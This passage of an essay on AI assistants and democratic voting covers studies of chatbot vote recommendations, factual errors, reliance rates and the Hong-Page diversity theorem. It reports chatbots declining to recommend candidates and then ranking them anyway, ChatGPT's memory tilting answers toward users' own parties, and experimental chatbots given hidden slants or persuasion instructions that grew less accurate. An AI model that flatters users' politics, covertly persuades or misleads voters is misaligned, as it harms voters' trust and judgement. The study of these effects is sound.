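But random errors cancel only if they are about equally common on each side. Liberties found that the chatbots usually matched supporters of Fidesz, the governing party, with Fidesz, but often matched supporters of its main rival, Tisza, with other parties. Suppose Tisza leads by 48 percent to 46, and a tenth of each party's voters let a chatbot choose for them. If the chatbot sends half of these Tisza supporters and a tenth of these Fidesz supporters to smaller parties, Tisza's lead falls from two points to less than a tenth of a point. This can happen even if no two users get the same wrong answer. In the real election, Tisza won a two-thirds majority,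 and Simon does not claim that chatbots affected the outcome.

Both systems often began by saying that they could not tell users how to vote, then ranked the parties anyway. NPR found similar behaviour before the US midterms in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises McQue's story, for which NPR posed as a liberal, a conservative and an independent voter and asked Meta AI, Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini about races in New York. All five declined to recommend candidates at first. When NPR asked again and said that the user was in a hurry, all except Gemini gave the liberal and the conservative lists of candidates to consider, but none gave the independent a list.

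In Japan too, models more often advised voters who had stated a position. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash refused 66 percent of requests from voters who gave no opinion and almost none from voters who gave one, while Grok never refused. Refusals therefore affect how many people, and which people, share an adviser's errors. If most assistants decline and one does not, voters who insist on a recommendation will tend to end up using that one.

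### Wrong facts

The US results on factual errors come from a separate study by the consultancy Dewey Digital for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. Gardner (2026) reports in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that the study covered seven AI services and 63 close races. In an October sample, 13.9 percent of answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date, and 5.9 percent could have misled a voter, for example about a deadline.

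The services differed widely in accuracy. On voting questions, Claude gave wrong or outdated answers one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. Anthropic, which makes Claude, told NPR that some safeguards may have been off because the nonprofit's researchers had partly used an interface meant for software developers. According to Bot Mutiny, the nonprofit replied that it had compared those answers with ones from Claude's website and found them similar.

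The services' error rates differed too much for them all to have been repeating the same false information, so many of the errors must have been made by only one or two services. But an error that only Claude makes can still reach all its users. In one case, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan congressional district that were later than the real ones, and anyone there who asked the same question could have received the same dates.

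The services do share some sources of error. When researchers asked about opponents' attacks on a candidate, reference sites such as Wikipedia fell from 18 to 4 percent of citations, and local news rose to 31 percent. Gardner attributes the shift to the question rather than the service. If a campaign gets a false accusation into several local news stories, different assistants may therefore find it when voters ask about it.

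Errors can also cluster among people who speak the same language. The services refused or failed to answer 32 percent of voting questions in Spanish, compared with 14 percent of the same questions in English. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) found that four of six models failed to answer more than 40 percent of Spanish prompts accurately and completely. More encouragingly, when researchers in the same study put false or misleading claims into English prompts, no model endorsed them more than 4 percent of the time.

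Overall error rates vary greatly between studies. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36 percent of four chatbots' answers about elections contained at least one factual error. Gardner reports a rate of 5.1 percent for clear factual errors across all questions. The studies used different questions and standards, and neither figure measures how often several chatbots made the same mistake, which matters more for the result of a majority vote.

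### Have newer models changed the results?

Most of the models in these studies are out of date, so the exact figures are a poor guide to what AI systems would tell a voter today. Kohli's panel included GPT-4o, from 2024, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 2025. The Dutch test is more than a year old. Companies have since replaced all these models.

AI systems have probably improved most in factual accuracy. Yamil Velez told The Philadelphia Inquirer in July 2026 that AI tools were becoming more accurate, and that a year earlier he would have advised voters to rely on an internet search instead. States United also found improvement, although chatbots still gave incomplete answers and often relied on crowdsourced websites.

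There is less evidence that the models' political leanings have changed. After Japan's election, Miyazaki and Hall tested the companies' most powerful models at the time (Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, xAI's Grok 4.20 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro), and all four still favoured the Communist Party for left-leaning voters. Brookings found that most chatbots' results on political quizzes changed little over time, with Grok as the exception. Newer assistants may therefore make fewer mistakes but share more of the ones that remain, as Kim and colleagues' results would suggest.

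How much the answers vary between users is less clear. In *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*, Hsu describes work by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who said it was too early to draw firm conclusions about systematic bias or accuracy. Most of the other tests used invented voters and short prompts, so they can't show whether Adam Johnson's neighbour would have ended up with the same candidates after hours of conversation like his.

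### Parties and newspapers already correlate votes

None of these tests measured how correlated voters' errors already were, so they cannot show how much correlation AI adds. Velez similarly asked what the alternative was, since few voters will spend hours researching candidates in a county clerk's office. Morgan Wack, who studies political persuasion at the University of Zurich, said in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) that search engines were never perfectly neutral either.

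Chatbots also pass on errors from existing media. In Gardner's data, local and regional news made up 17 percent of citations and national news about 11 percent. If a local paper misreports the cost of a bond, its readers and some chatbot users may make the same mistake. The chatbot would then have spread the paper's error to more people. But a chatbot could also reduce the paper's influence by citing a second source with the right figure.

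Parties correlate votes much more strongly than these chatbots' errors were correlated, but rival parties can cancel each other out. Imagine a million people voting on a ballot measure. Party A's 400,000 followers all vote for the better option, and party B's 400,000 followers all vote against it. The other 200,000 judge for themselves, and 55 percent of them choose the better option, so it wins by 510,000 votes to 490,000. Suppose 2 percent of each group switch to following an AI assistant that recommends the worse option. The better option then drops to 499,800 votes and loses. The assistant changes the result with only 20,000 followers because the parties' votes cancel out and leave a narrow lead.

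When the larger party is wrong, the assistant can do the opposite. If 450,000 voters follow the wrong party and 350,000 the right one, the better option gets only 460,000 votes without AI. About 7.5 percent of the voters in each group could reverse the result by following an assistant that recommends the better option. This would require some of the larger party's followers to trust the assistant over their own party.

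## How many voters ask AI systems, and how far they follow them

AI advice can change the result of an election only if enough voters follow it, which is premise 4 of the argument. Surveys measure how many people consult an assistant, and experiments measure how much talking to one changes their opinions. Neither directly measures the reliance rate π, the probability that a voter follows the assistant's verdict instead of her own judgement.

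### How many people ask

Between 12 and 18 October 2026, shortly before the US midterms, the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,273 adults. Eight percent said they were using chatbots to find information about the elections, according to *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), an article on the local news site FingerLakes1.com. Adults under 50 were more likely to do so (11 percent) than older ones (4 percent). Of the 427 people in the group using chatbots this way, 76 percent looked up candidates' positions, 71 percent checked claims they had come across, and 40 percent wanted suggestions about how to choose whom to vote for. Those who wanted suggestions make up about 3 percent of all adults.

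Pew Research Center (2026) reported in June that about a quarter of Americans use chatbots daily, so lack of access can't explain these low figures.

Other surveys asked people about their plans to use AI, its advice, or their comfort with it. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) reports a Change Research poll of registered voters. Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026) covers how people feel about AI advice. AlgoSoc's *1 in 10 Dutch citizens are likely to ask AI* (2025) gives results from a consortium of Dutch universities. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of people in Britain in the four days after the July 2024 general election.

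| Survey | Date and sample | What respondents said | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | October 2026, 5,273 US adults | They use chatbots for information about the 2026 elections | 8% |
| Change Research | May 2026, 1,892 US registered voters | They are very or somewhat likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates | 15% |
| Verasight | March 2026, 1,000 US adults | They are not comfortable using a chatbot to help decide which candidate to vote for | 63% |
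| AlgoSoc | October 2025, 1,220 Dutch citizens | They are likely to ask an AI tool for advice on candidates, parties or election issues | 10% |
| Luettgau and colleagues | July 2024, 2,499 UK adults eligible to vote | They used conversational AI for information relevant to their vote | 13% |

Far more people are comfortable with AI advice on voting than want it. In Verasight's survey, 37 percent were at least somewhat comfortable with letting a chatbot help them choose a candidate, about twelve times the share of adults who told Pew they wanted such help. The share who say they plan to use AI for election information has hardly grown. AP-NORC's *There Is Bipartisan Concern About the Use of AI* (2023) found that 14 percent of US adults were at least somewhat likely to use it for information about the 2024 presidential election, close to Change Research's figure two and a half years later.

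Survey results depend heavily on the question asked. Luettgau and colleagues found that 9 percent of people named AI chatbots when asked which sources they had used for political information, but got 13 percent by asking chatbot users what they had used chatbots for. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), by the Algorithms+Elections Project, a research group at Princeton University, cites American estimates ranging from Pew's 8 percent to 40 percent. Many people also see AI-written summaries above their search results without choosing to consult an AI system. In the Change Research poll, 62 percent of voters planned to use Google to learn about candidates.

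None of these American surveys took place after the midterms. AlgoSoc notes that many people turn to online voting tools only in the last days of a campaign, so more Americans may have consulted chatbots by election day than Pew found in mid-October. AlgoSoc also suspects that some people hide their use of chatbots because they think others disapprove of it.

### Asking, getting an answer and following it

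Most people who ask an AI system about politics aren't asking how to vote. Bode and Groome report in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (2026) that Jonathan Nagler, a political scientist at New York University, analysed conversations with Grok and ChatGPT and found that between 5 and 18 percent of queries were political. He found many more factual questions, such as when an election takes place, than requests for a judgement. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that information seeking, writing and work on documents made up 89.5 percent of users' political messages.

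In Britain, far more people report using AI to find election information than to decide how to vote. One in five UK adults said they had used an AI chatbot or AI search for information on the 2026 elections that included Scotland's, according to *Voters are using AI to fact check*. Erikson puts the share who had used a chatbot to decide how to vote before that year's local elections at about 5 percent.

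Even voters who ask for a recommendation may not get one. In the last four days before the midterms, the Algorithms+Elections Project had 160 ChatGPT users in five states ask a set of questions through their own accounts, including whom to vote for in the Texas Senate race if the cost of living mattered most. Two AI models rated the answers and found an outright recommendation in only 2 of the 576 that dealt with voting advice. A user who keeps pressing may get further, as NPR's reporters did when they said they were in a hurry.

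The same test offers some support for Adam Johnson's complaint that ChatGPT is a people pleaser. When the researchers turned on ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, its answers moved towards the user's own party by an average of 0.1 standard deviations. An average shift that small would not stop users from sharing an error, but the shift was sometimes much larger. For example, a Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy got a neutral answer with memory off and a recommendation to vote for the Democratic candidate with memory on.

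Estimating π therefore takes several steps. Suppose 8 percent of voters consult an assistant about an election and 40 percent of them want help choosing. If half of those get a clear suggestion, and half of the people who get one follow it, then π is

0.08 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.008,

or 0.8 percent. The last two fractions are guesses, but π would be only 3.2 percent even if both were 1. That is well below the 9 percent or so at which a wrong adviser overturns the majority when p is 0.55. If Pew's figures are roughly right, premise 4 probably doesn't yet hold for national contests that voters know a good deal about, unless those contests are very close.

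It could still hold further down the ballot, where voters know much less. In a hypothetical school board race with 10,000 voters, 300 copy the same recommendation for the worse candidate. If 51 percent of the others choose the better candidate, she leads among them by 4,947 to 4,753, but the 300 followers make her lose by about 100 votes. If 55 percent of them choose her, she wins by 670.

A national average can't show which of these cases a town is in, because it combines people who ask about the presidency with people who ask about the school board, and university towns with retirement communities. In the Change Research poll, voters under 35 were nearly three times as likely as those over 65 to plan on using a chatbot. Voters who hadn't decided which party to support for Congress were less likely than others to plan on using one (9 percent), which makes AI advice less of a threat in that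 contest. But many people who already know how they will vote for Congress are undecided about judicial candidates they have never heard of.

### Chatbots with instructions to persuade

A conversation with an AI assistant can change a voter's opinion even if she wanted only information, not advice. The best-known experiments on this used chatbots that researchers had set up to change people's minds. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes one that Lin and colleagues published in *Nature*. The researchers randomly assigned more than 2,000 people to talk to a chatbot that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. After about six minutes, the pro-Harris chatbot had moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale.

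Few of these people would necessarily have changed their votes. A Trump supporter who moves from 10 to 14 on such a scale still votes for Trump, while someone who starts at 49 may switch. The number of changed votes depends on how many people start near the middle, so a 3.9-point shift does not mean that 3.9 percent of voters followed the chatbot.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues examined what makes such chatbots persuasive. They randomly varied the models' instructions, counted the models' claims and measured participants' attitudes after the conversations. Instructions that led models to make more factual claims also tended to make them more persuasive. But techniques that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. In the opinion-leader model, these techniques would raise π and lower q, so more voters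 would follow a less accurate adviser. *AI chatbots can persuade voters to change their minds* (2025), a commentary in *Nature*, adds that chatbots got more facts wrong when they argued for right-wing positions.

A chatbot can also have a hidden slant. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) gave 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats a liberal, conservative or neutral chatbot without telling them which. All three ran on GPT-3.5, and the researchers biased two of them with hidden instructions.

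In one task, participants discussed obscure topics, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to end than ordinary marriage. On topics that conservatives usually support, the odds of a larger shift in the conservative direction were about 2.7 times as high for Democrats who used the conservative chatbot as for Democrats who used the neutral one. In the other task, participants played a mayor dividing leftover money among education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services. After talking to the conservative chatbot, Democrats cut education's share by an average of 5.7 points and raised the share for veterans' services by 5.5. Republicans who talked to the liberal chatbot raised education's share by 5.0 points and cut public safety's by 6.6.

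Estlund's defence of opinion leaders depends on voters following an adviser less when it is wrong. Fisher and colleagues found little sign of this, because participants who recognised the AI's bias were swayed no less than those who didn't. Those who knew more about AI in general were swayed slightly less. People may defer more carefully in a real election, where they can consult other sources and the outcome matters to them. But the topics resembled an obscure local race in that most people began with few opinions of their own. In over 80 percent of conversations, participants started by asking what the topic was.

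### Ordinary assistants

The effects of persuasive chatbots show what could happen if a company or a government instructed an assistant to support a candidate. They are a poor estimate of the effects of commercial assistants, which generally don't have such instructions.

An assistant can still shift opinion without anyone intending it to. On topics that liberals usually support, the neutral chatbot in Fisher and colleagues' study moved both Democrats and Republicans in the liberal direction. Even small shifts don't cancel out across voters if they all go in the same direction, just as shared errors don't.

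Other experiments found that ordinary assistants changed little or had the same effect as a search engine. Luettgau and colleagues had 1,147 UK residents research two of four topics (climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 policy). Some used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a Mistral model, and others used an internet search engine. Both groups came to believe true statements more and false ones less on the topics they had researched, by almost the same amount. Chatbot users took about 18 minutes and search engine users almost 20.

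Participants also became more favourable to progressive views on the topics they had researched, by almost the same amount whether they used a chatbot or read web pages. A common shift among chatbot users therefore does not by itself show that AI has made voters' errors more correlated, since they might have shifted the same way after reading web pages.

In another experiment, with 1,711 people, Luettgau and colleagues instructed GPT-4o either to flatter users' existing beliefs or to argue for a randomly chosen side. Neither version changed beliefs more than the ordinary one, which seems to conflict with Lin's and Hackenburg's results on persuasion. The task may explain the difference, since someone looking up facts about immigration can ignore arguments that someone debating a candidate's merits has to answer. Luettgau and colleagues also acknowledge that they tested short sessions and older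 models that mostly did not search the web.

In *AI chatbots and political learning*, Taylor and Richey similarly found that Americans who used ChatGPT to research crime rates and vaccine safety learned more than people who had no help, and about as much as people who used Google. If voters keep what they learn and then judge for themselves, p rises, and a wrong adviser needs more followers to change the result. But the benefit depends on the information being accurate, and neither study tested knowledge of candidates for a county office.

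People can also like an assistant's advice without acting on it. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) describes an experiment with 572 people, about a quarter of whom served as advisers. The rest decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another participant and some with nobody. People preferred the AI's advice, but neither kind of advice changed how much they gave. This may not hold for voting, because most people probably know how generous they want to be, while many have no idea which judge to vote for. AI can also affect behaviour in other settings, as *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports.

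### Chatbots and older voting tools

Voters in much of Europe have long taken advice from questionnaires such as StemWijzer, known as voting advice applications. *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (Zhu, Kempermann and colleagues, 2025) reports that Germans used the government-funded Wahl-O-Mat 14.8 million times before the 2024 European election. The paper equates this to 37 percent of eligible voters, but that divides the uses by the roughly 39.5 million people who voted. The share of eligible voters is about 24 percent, and less if some people used the tool more than once. Even so, this one questionnaire probably reached a larger share of German voters than all chatbots together reached in Pew's American survey.

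Earlier research reviewed by Zhu and colleagues found that voting advice applications increase political knowledge, interest and turnout. Comparisons between users and non-users can exaggerate these effects, since users tend to be better educated and more interested in politics, and many would have voted anyway. Gains in knowledge and turnout also don't show that voters follow the advice. A voter may learn from Wahl-O-Mat that two parties disagree about nuclear power and still vote for the party that came third in her results.

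Zhu and colleagues tried to combine the questionnaire with a chatbot. Before the 2024 election, 331 people in Germany used their system, which ran on GPT-4o. Users could ask it anything, then give their views on policy statements, after which it ranked the parties they had selected. *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* reports that the median user gave 5 out of 7 to the statement that they had "gained more understanding of the political landscape". People with less education were more likely to feel informed, which is encouraging because the older questionnaires mostly attract educated voters.

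This is much weaker evidence of learning than the experiments. Participants rated their own progress, and everyone used the chatbot, so there was no comparison group. They were also unusual: their median age was 30, they leaned left, and 88 percent had used Wahl-O-Mat before. Zhu and colleagues found that the chatbot encouraged people to reflect on their opinions, and sometimes to rationalise them, without necessarily changing them.

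*Chatbot-Driven Voting Aid Applications Increase Knowledge about Party Positions* (2025) reports three experiments with young adults that tested a similar chatbot, which took its information from official party documents. Participants learned more about where the parties stood, but the effects on how they planned to vote and on their opinions of the parties were weaker. Balanced information therefore seems to teach people more than it changes how they plan to vote. An assistant that simply named a party might have the opposite effect.

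### An experiment that would measure reliance

Counting how often voters agree with an assistant would overestimate π, because people can agree with advice they have never seen. *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026) compares AI recommendations with the votes that 6,022 Germans reported after the 2025 federal election. Some of these voters will have chosen the recommended party simply because it suited them.

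A better way to measure π is to randomise the recommendation. Take people who plan to ask an assistant about a ballot measure, and let chance decide whether it recommends "yes" or "no". If s is the share who would vote yes without advice, the share voting yes among those who hear "yes" is

π + (1 − π)s,

and among those who hear "no" it is

(1 − π)s.

π is the difference between the shares of the two groups that vote yes. If 64 percent vote yes in the first group and 44 percent in the second, π is 20 percent among these users. The researchers can estimate π without knowing whether the measure is a good idea. If they do know, they can add a third group that gets no recommendation, estimate the rate separately for right and wrong advice, and see whether people follow right advice more often than wrong advice.

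*What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) explains that randomly giving some people a chatbot and others none shows the effect of being in the chatbot group, but does not isolate the effect of anything in the conversations, because users help to shape them. For example, a therapist and an internet troll may get very different answers from the same chatbot.

Even the better experiment measures the recommendation's whole effect, including how far it persuades people who think carefully about the reasons given with it. To separate persuasion from deference, researchers could give some users a bare verdict and others the same verdict with reasons. To estimate π for the whole electorate, they would also have to multiply the result by the share of voters who get such a verdict in the contest being studied. If that share is 3 percent and users follow the verdict 20 percent of the time,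 π is 0.6 percent.

A study would need about 1,600 people in each of its two main groups to reliably detect a difference of five percentage points. The larger obstacle is that researchers shouldn't give thousands of voters bad advice in a real election. They could use a mock election, which would be somewhat less realistic, or they could study real voters by using the fact that assistants sometimes answer the same question differently. If two similar voters ask ChatGPT the same thing and it favours different candidates purely by chance, researchers could survey them later and compare how they voted.

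No published study appears to have measured π in a real election. Luettgau and colleagues describe field data linking chatbot use to attitudes and behaviour as "extremely sparse". The Algorithms+Elections Project has shown that volunteers will let researchers record what ChatGPT tells them in their own accounts, but its results so far don't include how those volunteers voted. Researchers could ask them after the election, though 160 people would be far too few to measure π.

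## Whether a diverse electorate decides better than an able one

AI advice could also harm a democracy by leading people to think about problems in the same way, even if nobody copied a vote. Some epistemic democrats believe that many people decide better than one mainly because of cognitive diversity, meaning differences in how people frame a problem and search for answers. If so, a country of able citizens who think alike may decide worse than one of less able citizens who think differently from each other. The best-known support for this claim is a model by the social scientists Lu Hong and Scott Page.

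### Searching a ring in relay

Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, place 2,000 possible solutions to a problem on a ring and give each a random value between 0 and 100 for how good it is. Each problem solver follows a rule, which is an ordered list of three different step lengths from 1 to 12. Someone with the rule (2, 5, 9) looks two points ahead and moves there if the value is higher. She then does the same with five points, then nine, then two again, and stops when none of the three steps would take her higher. There are 12 × 11 × 10 = 1,320 such rules. A rule's ability is the average value it reaches over all 2,000 starting points.

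Members of a group take turns searching, each starting where the last got stuck, until none can find a higher point. Hong and Page compared groups of the most able rules with groups of rules drawn at random, and averaged the results over 50 trials.

| Group | Ablest rules | Random rules |
|---|---|---|
| 10 members, steps up to 12 | 92.6 | 94.5 |
| 20 members, steps up to 12 | 93.8 | 94.7 |
| 10 members, steps up to 20 | 93.5 | 96.1 |

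The random groups did better because a group gets stuck only where all its members do. The best rules on a given ring tend to use the same few steps, so they get stuck in the same places. The members of the random groups were also only slightly less able. In one run, the best of the 1,320 rules scored 87.3 on its own and the worst scored 84.3.

### The theorem

Hong and Page also proved a theorem, usually known as "diversity trumps ability". It has four main conditions:

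- No problem solver ever makes a solution worse.
- None of them always finds the best solution alone.
- For every solution except the best, at least one of them can find an improvement.
- One of them is better on average than each of the others.

The theorem concerns two groups of problem solvers of the same size. One is drawn at random, with repeats allowed. The other consists of the best performers from a much larger pool drawn in the same way. According to the theorem, with probability one, there are group and pool sizes at which the random group does better. A large enough random group contains every type of problem solver, so someone in it can always improve on anything short of the best solution. A large enough pool contains so many copies of the single best problem solver that the top performers are all copies of her, and they all get stuck in the same places.

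*Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) gives a small example that meets the conditions. The three problem solvers in it could be an engineer, a builder and a shopkeeper trying to improve their town's flood plan. The table shows which plan each of them reaches alone from each starting plan.

| Starting plan | Value | Engineer | Builder | Shopkeeper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
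| A | 25 | B | A | B |
| B | 50 | B | C | B |
| C | 75 | D | C | C |
| D | 100 | D | D | D |

The engineer is the most able, with an average result of 75, while the builder and the shopkeeper each average 68.75. Ten engineers would still average 75, because none of them can improve on plan B. The engineer and the builder together always reach plan D. Even the builder and the shopkeeper average 81.25 together, because they can get from A or B to C.

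### Landemore's argument for democracy

The political theorist Hélène Landemore uses these results to defend democracy against rule by a capable few. The argument in Landemore (2012), *Why the Many Are Smarter than the Few and Why It Matters*, has five steps:

1. Political questions have better and worse answers.
2. Democracies answer them by discussion, which produces and improves proposals, followed by a majority vote, which predicts which proposal is best.
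3. In discussion, a group's cognitive diversity matters more than its members' ability. In voting, the two matter equally.
4. Including more people makes a group more cognitively diverse, other things being equal.
5. Including everyone is therefore likely to lead to better decisions than leaving them to a few.

She illustrates the effect of discussion with the film *Twelve Angry Men*, in which all but one of the jurors first vote to convict. The lone dissenter has only a vague doubt, but he gets the others talking. Each notices something different in the evidence, and eventually they all vote to acquit.

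An alternative to step 5 is to pick a small group of experts who think differently from one another. In later work that Romaniega quotes, Landemore replies that nobody knows in advance which problems a country will face, so nobody knows which ways of thinking it will need. She argues that including everyone is the easiest way to cover them all.

Step 4 is the most at risk from AI. Another thousand citizens add little diversity if they think like those already included. Landemore accepts that a majority can amplify its members' shared prejudices, but she considers the worst case unlikely in a liberal society that encourages dissent. She wrote this a decade before millions of people began asking the same few AI assistants their questions.

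### Is the theorem trivial?

The mathematician Abigail Thompson argues in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) that the theorem does little more than restate its assumptions. Suppose there are six problem solvers, one for each face of a die. If we throw the die 50 times and add the matching problem solver to a group each time, the group will almost certainly include all six. If we instead throw it 10,000 times and keep the 50 best results, we will almost certainly get 50 copies of the best problem solver. The theorem assumes that copies achieve no more than one original, so it compares all six problem solvers with the best one alone. It also assumes that the six always succeed together and that none always succeeds alone, so it is unsurprising that the group of six does better.

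Thompson also found an error in the proof. It assumes that a problem solver who moves to a different solution has moved to a better one, but two solutions can have the same value. In her counterexample, all the problem solvers together do no better than the best one alone. The theorem is true if no two solutions are equally good.

Romaniega adds that copies of a real person would not behave like the copies in the theorem. A hundred copies of the mathematician Terence Tao, for example, would divide up a hard problem and get further than one. He also notes that under the theorem's assumptions, a large enough random group always agrees on the best solution, although Landemore accepts that real deliberation rarely ends in unanimity. He proves a rival theorem in which members can block each other's suggestions and ability trumps diversity. He thinks this shows only that small changes to the assumptions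 can reverse the conclusion, and that neither theorem shows anything about society.

The theorem is true despite these criticisms, but they make it a poor argument for democracy. The engineer and the builder do outperform any number of engineers. But a defender of democracy has to show that real citizens are like them, and above all that whenever most people are stuck, someone can find a better option and the others will recognise it as better. Barrett (2025), however, argues in *What Can We Learn from the Diversity Trumps Ability Theorem?* that critics are wrong to dismiss the theorem as irrelevant to real democracies.

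The simulation doesn't rely on the theorem and breaks its conditions. On a ring of 2,000 points with steps of up to 20, everyone gets stuck at the second-highest point unless the highest is within the next 20 points, which has about a 1 percent chance. Thompson reproduced Hong and Page's results but thinks they show only that adding randomness can improve a search, which computer scientists have long known. When she built groups that were as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's own measure, they did worse than the median random group.

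Romaniega notes that Kuehn and Singer have published replies to Thompson, and that such replies focus mainly on the simulation. *Wisdom of Crowds, Wisdom of the Few*, by Grim, Singer and colleagues, argues that random groups do well because their members have more step lengths to try between them. Thompson's own data support this. In the run she prints, the ten most able rules use 10 of the 20 possible step lengths, while the ten random rules use 19.

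Grim and colleagues also built groups whose members repeated one another's steps as little as possible, and these groups beat random ones in every case they tested. This can be reconciled with Thompson's result because Hong and Page's measure of diversity compares rules position by position. It treats (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2) as completely different, although both use the same three steps. Thompson's groups could therefore score highly on this measure and still have few distinct steps to try.

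### When expertise wins

The ablest rules in Hong and Page's simulation aren't experts in any ordinary sense. An expert on livestock should be able to judge more than one herd, but a rule that does well on one ring has little advantage on the next, because every point has a random value. Grim and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.16 between a rule's scores on two such rings, and suggest that the best performers are merely the luckiest.

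They therefore made the ring smoother by assigning random values to only some points and connecting these with slopes. When the random points were about four apart on average, the correlation between a rule's scores on two rings rose to 0.98, so a rule that did well on one ring now usually did well on another. At about the same smoothness, groups of the most able rules matched random groups. On smoother rings they did slightly better, for example scoring 0.760 to the random groups' 0.756 on a scale from 0 to 1 when the random points were six apart.

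Random groups could win again if the rules had more steps to choose from. With random points eight apart, groups of the most able rules won when steps went up to 12, but random groups won when steps went up to 24 or more. Grim and colleagues also tested groups whose members all searched at once from the best point found so far, instead of taking turns. With this method, the best groups of nine combined three or four of the most able rules with five or six random ones.

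*Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* also replicated Hong and Page's models and reached a more sceptical conclusion: diversity may sometimes beat ability, but the models give no reliable evidence of when. In *Diversity and Democracy*, Holman, Berger and colleagues criticise using the models to argue for democracy over rule by experts.

Knowledge of water plants probably carries over from one county to the next, so the $300 million water bond may resemble a smooth ring. A county's decision about how to revive its main street may resemble a rougher one. A mixed group looks like the safest choice in both cases.

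### Searching together and counting votes

Hong and Page's result concerns people who improve on each other's solutions, which voters in a polling booth can't do. Suppose the town's starting point is plan A, and the engineer, the builder and the shopkeeper each vote for the best plan they can reach alone. Plan B wins by two votes to one and is worth 50. If they talk instead, the engineer suggests B, the builder improves it to C, and the engineer improves that to D, which is worth 100. Discussion lets one person with a good idea persuade everyone else, rather than just cast one vote. A juror does this in *Twelve Angry Men*, where a majority vote would have convicted the defendant on the first ballot.

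The relay also requires everyone to agree on which of two plans is better once they have seen both. That is plausible for flood plans if the residents share an aim, but not for the abortion measure, because people disagree about what would count as an improvement.

For voting, Landemore relies on another result, which applies when a group averages its members' estimates:

(group's error)² = average of (individual error)² − variance of the estimates.

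Suppose a flood wall will cost $10 million, and two residents guess $8 million and $13 million. Their average guess is $10.5 million, so the group's squared error, in millions, is 0.25. This equals the average of the individual squared errors, 4 and 9, minus the variance of the guesses (6.5 − 6.25). Landemore infers from this relationship that diversity matters as much as ability. Romaniega objects that one can't assume the individual errors stay the same when the variance increases. If the guesses were $5 million and $16 million, the variance would rise by 24, but so would the average squared error, and the group would be no more accurate.

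Landemore's argument about voters who use different criteria fits elections better, since elections don't average estimates. One voter may judge presidential candidates by their competence on social issues, and another by their competence on economic ones. Since they look at different things, one will often be right where the other is wrong. An AI assistant that gave both voters the same criteria might make each better informed but would remove some of this protection against shared mistakes.

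### Diversity as less copying

Karge connects diversity with voting by defining it more narrowly. One electorate is more diverse than another of the same size if its members are less likely to follow an opinion leader (a lower π). It is more competent if the average voter's unaided margin in favour of the correct option (Δp) is higher.

Take two electorates that both start with the same Δp and π. The first then becomes more competent, so that its margin rises by λ. The second becomes more diverse, so that its π falls by ε. Karge shows that the second has the better guarantee of a correct result when

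ε ≥ λ(1 − π)/(Δp + 1).

The inequality comes from the case in which the leader is wrong. The correct option's lead is then (1 − π)Δp − π. Extra competence adds λ(1 − π) to this lead, and less copying adds ε(Δp + 1), so the inequality says which of the two adds more. (They are equal when the two sides are.)

In Karge's example, Δp is 0.5, π is 0.2 and λ is 0.1, so ε must be at least 0.1 × 0.8/1.5, or about 0.053. With two options, voters who are right 75 percent of the time and follow the leader less than 14.7 percent of the time are therefore safer than voters who are right 80 percent of the time and follow the leader 20 percent of the time.

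The same reasoning applies to an assistant that teaches voters but also makes them more likely to copy it. Suppose it raises the accuracy of voters who judge for themselves from 55 to 57 percent, so that Δp goes from 0.10 to 0.14. If 5 percent of voters followed an adviser before, the correct option led by 4.5 points when the adviser was wrong. With the assistant, the lead when it is wrong falls below 4.5 points if more than about 8.3 percent of voters follow it, and disappears at about 12.3 percent.

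Karge's comparison assumes the worst case, that the leader is never right, so it shows how well an electorate can withstand bad advice but not whether following good advice would help. Karge also means something different by diversity than Hong and Page do. A million voters who ignore all leaders would count as perfectly diverse for Karge, even if they all frame the question the same way.

### What AI does to the range of ideas

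The town's flood plan shows how an assistant could improve everyone's thinking and still make a group worse. Suppose the assistant reasons exactly as the engineer does. If the builder and the shopkeeper let it think for them, each one's average score rises from 68.75 to 75, but their average as a pair falls from 81.25 to 75 because they now get stuck at the same plan. If they instead add the assistant's ideas to their own, the pair reaches plan D every time.

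An experiment on this question has to measure groups as well as individuals. Researchers could randomly assign people to study a ballot measure with the same assistant, with a search engine or on their own, ask them to list the considerations that matter, and count how many different ones each group lists. The search engine group is important because people who read the same top results may also have similar ideas.

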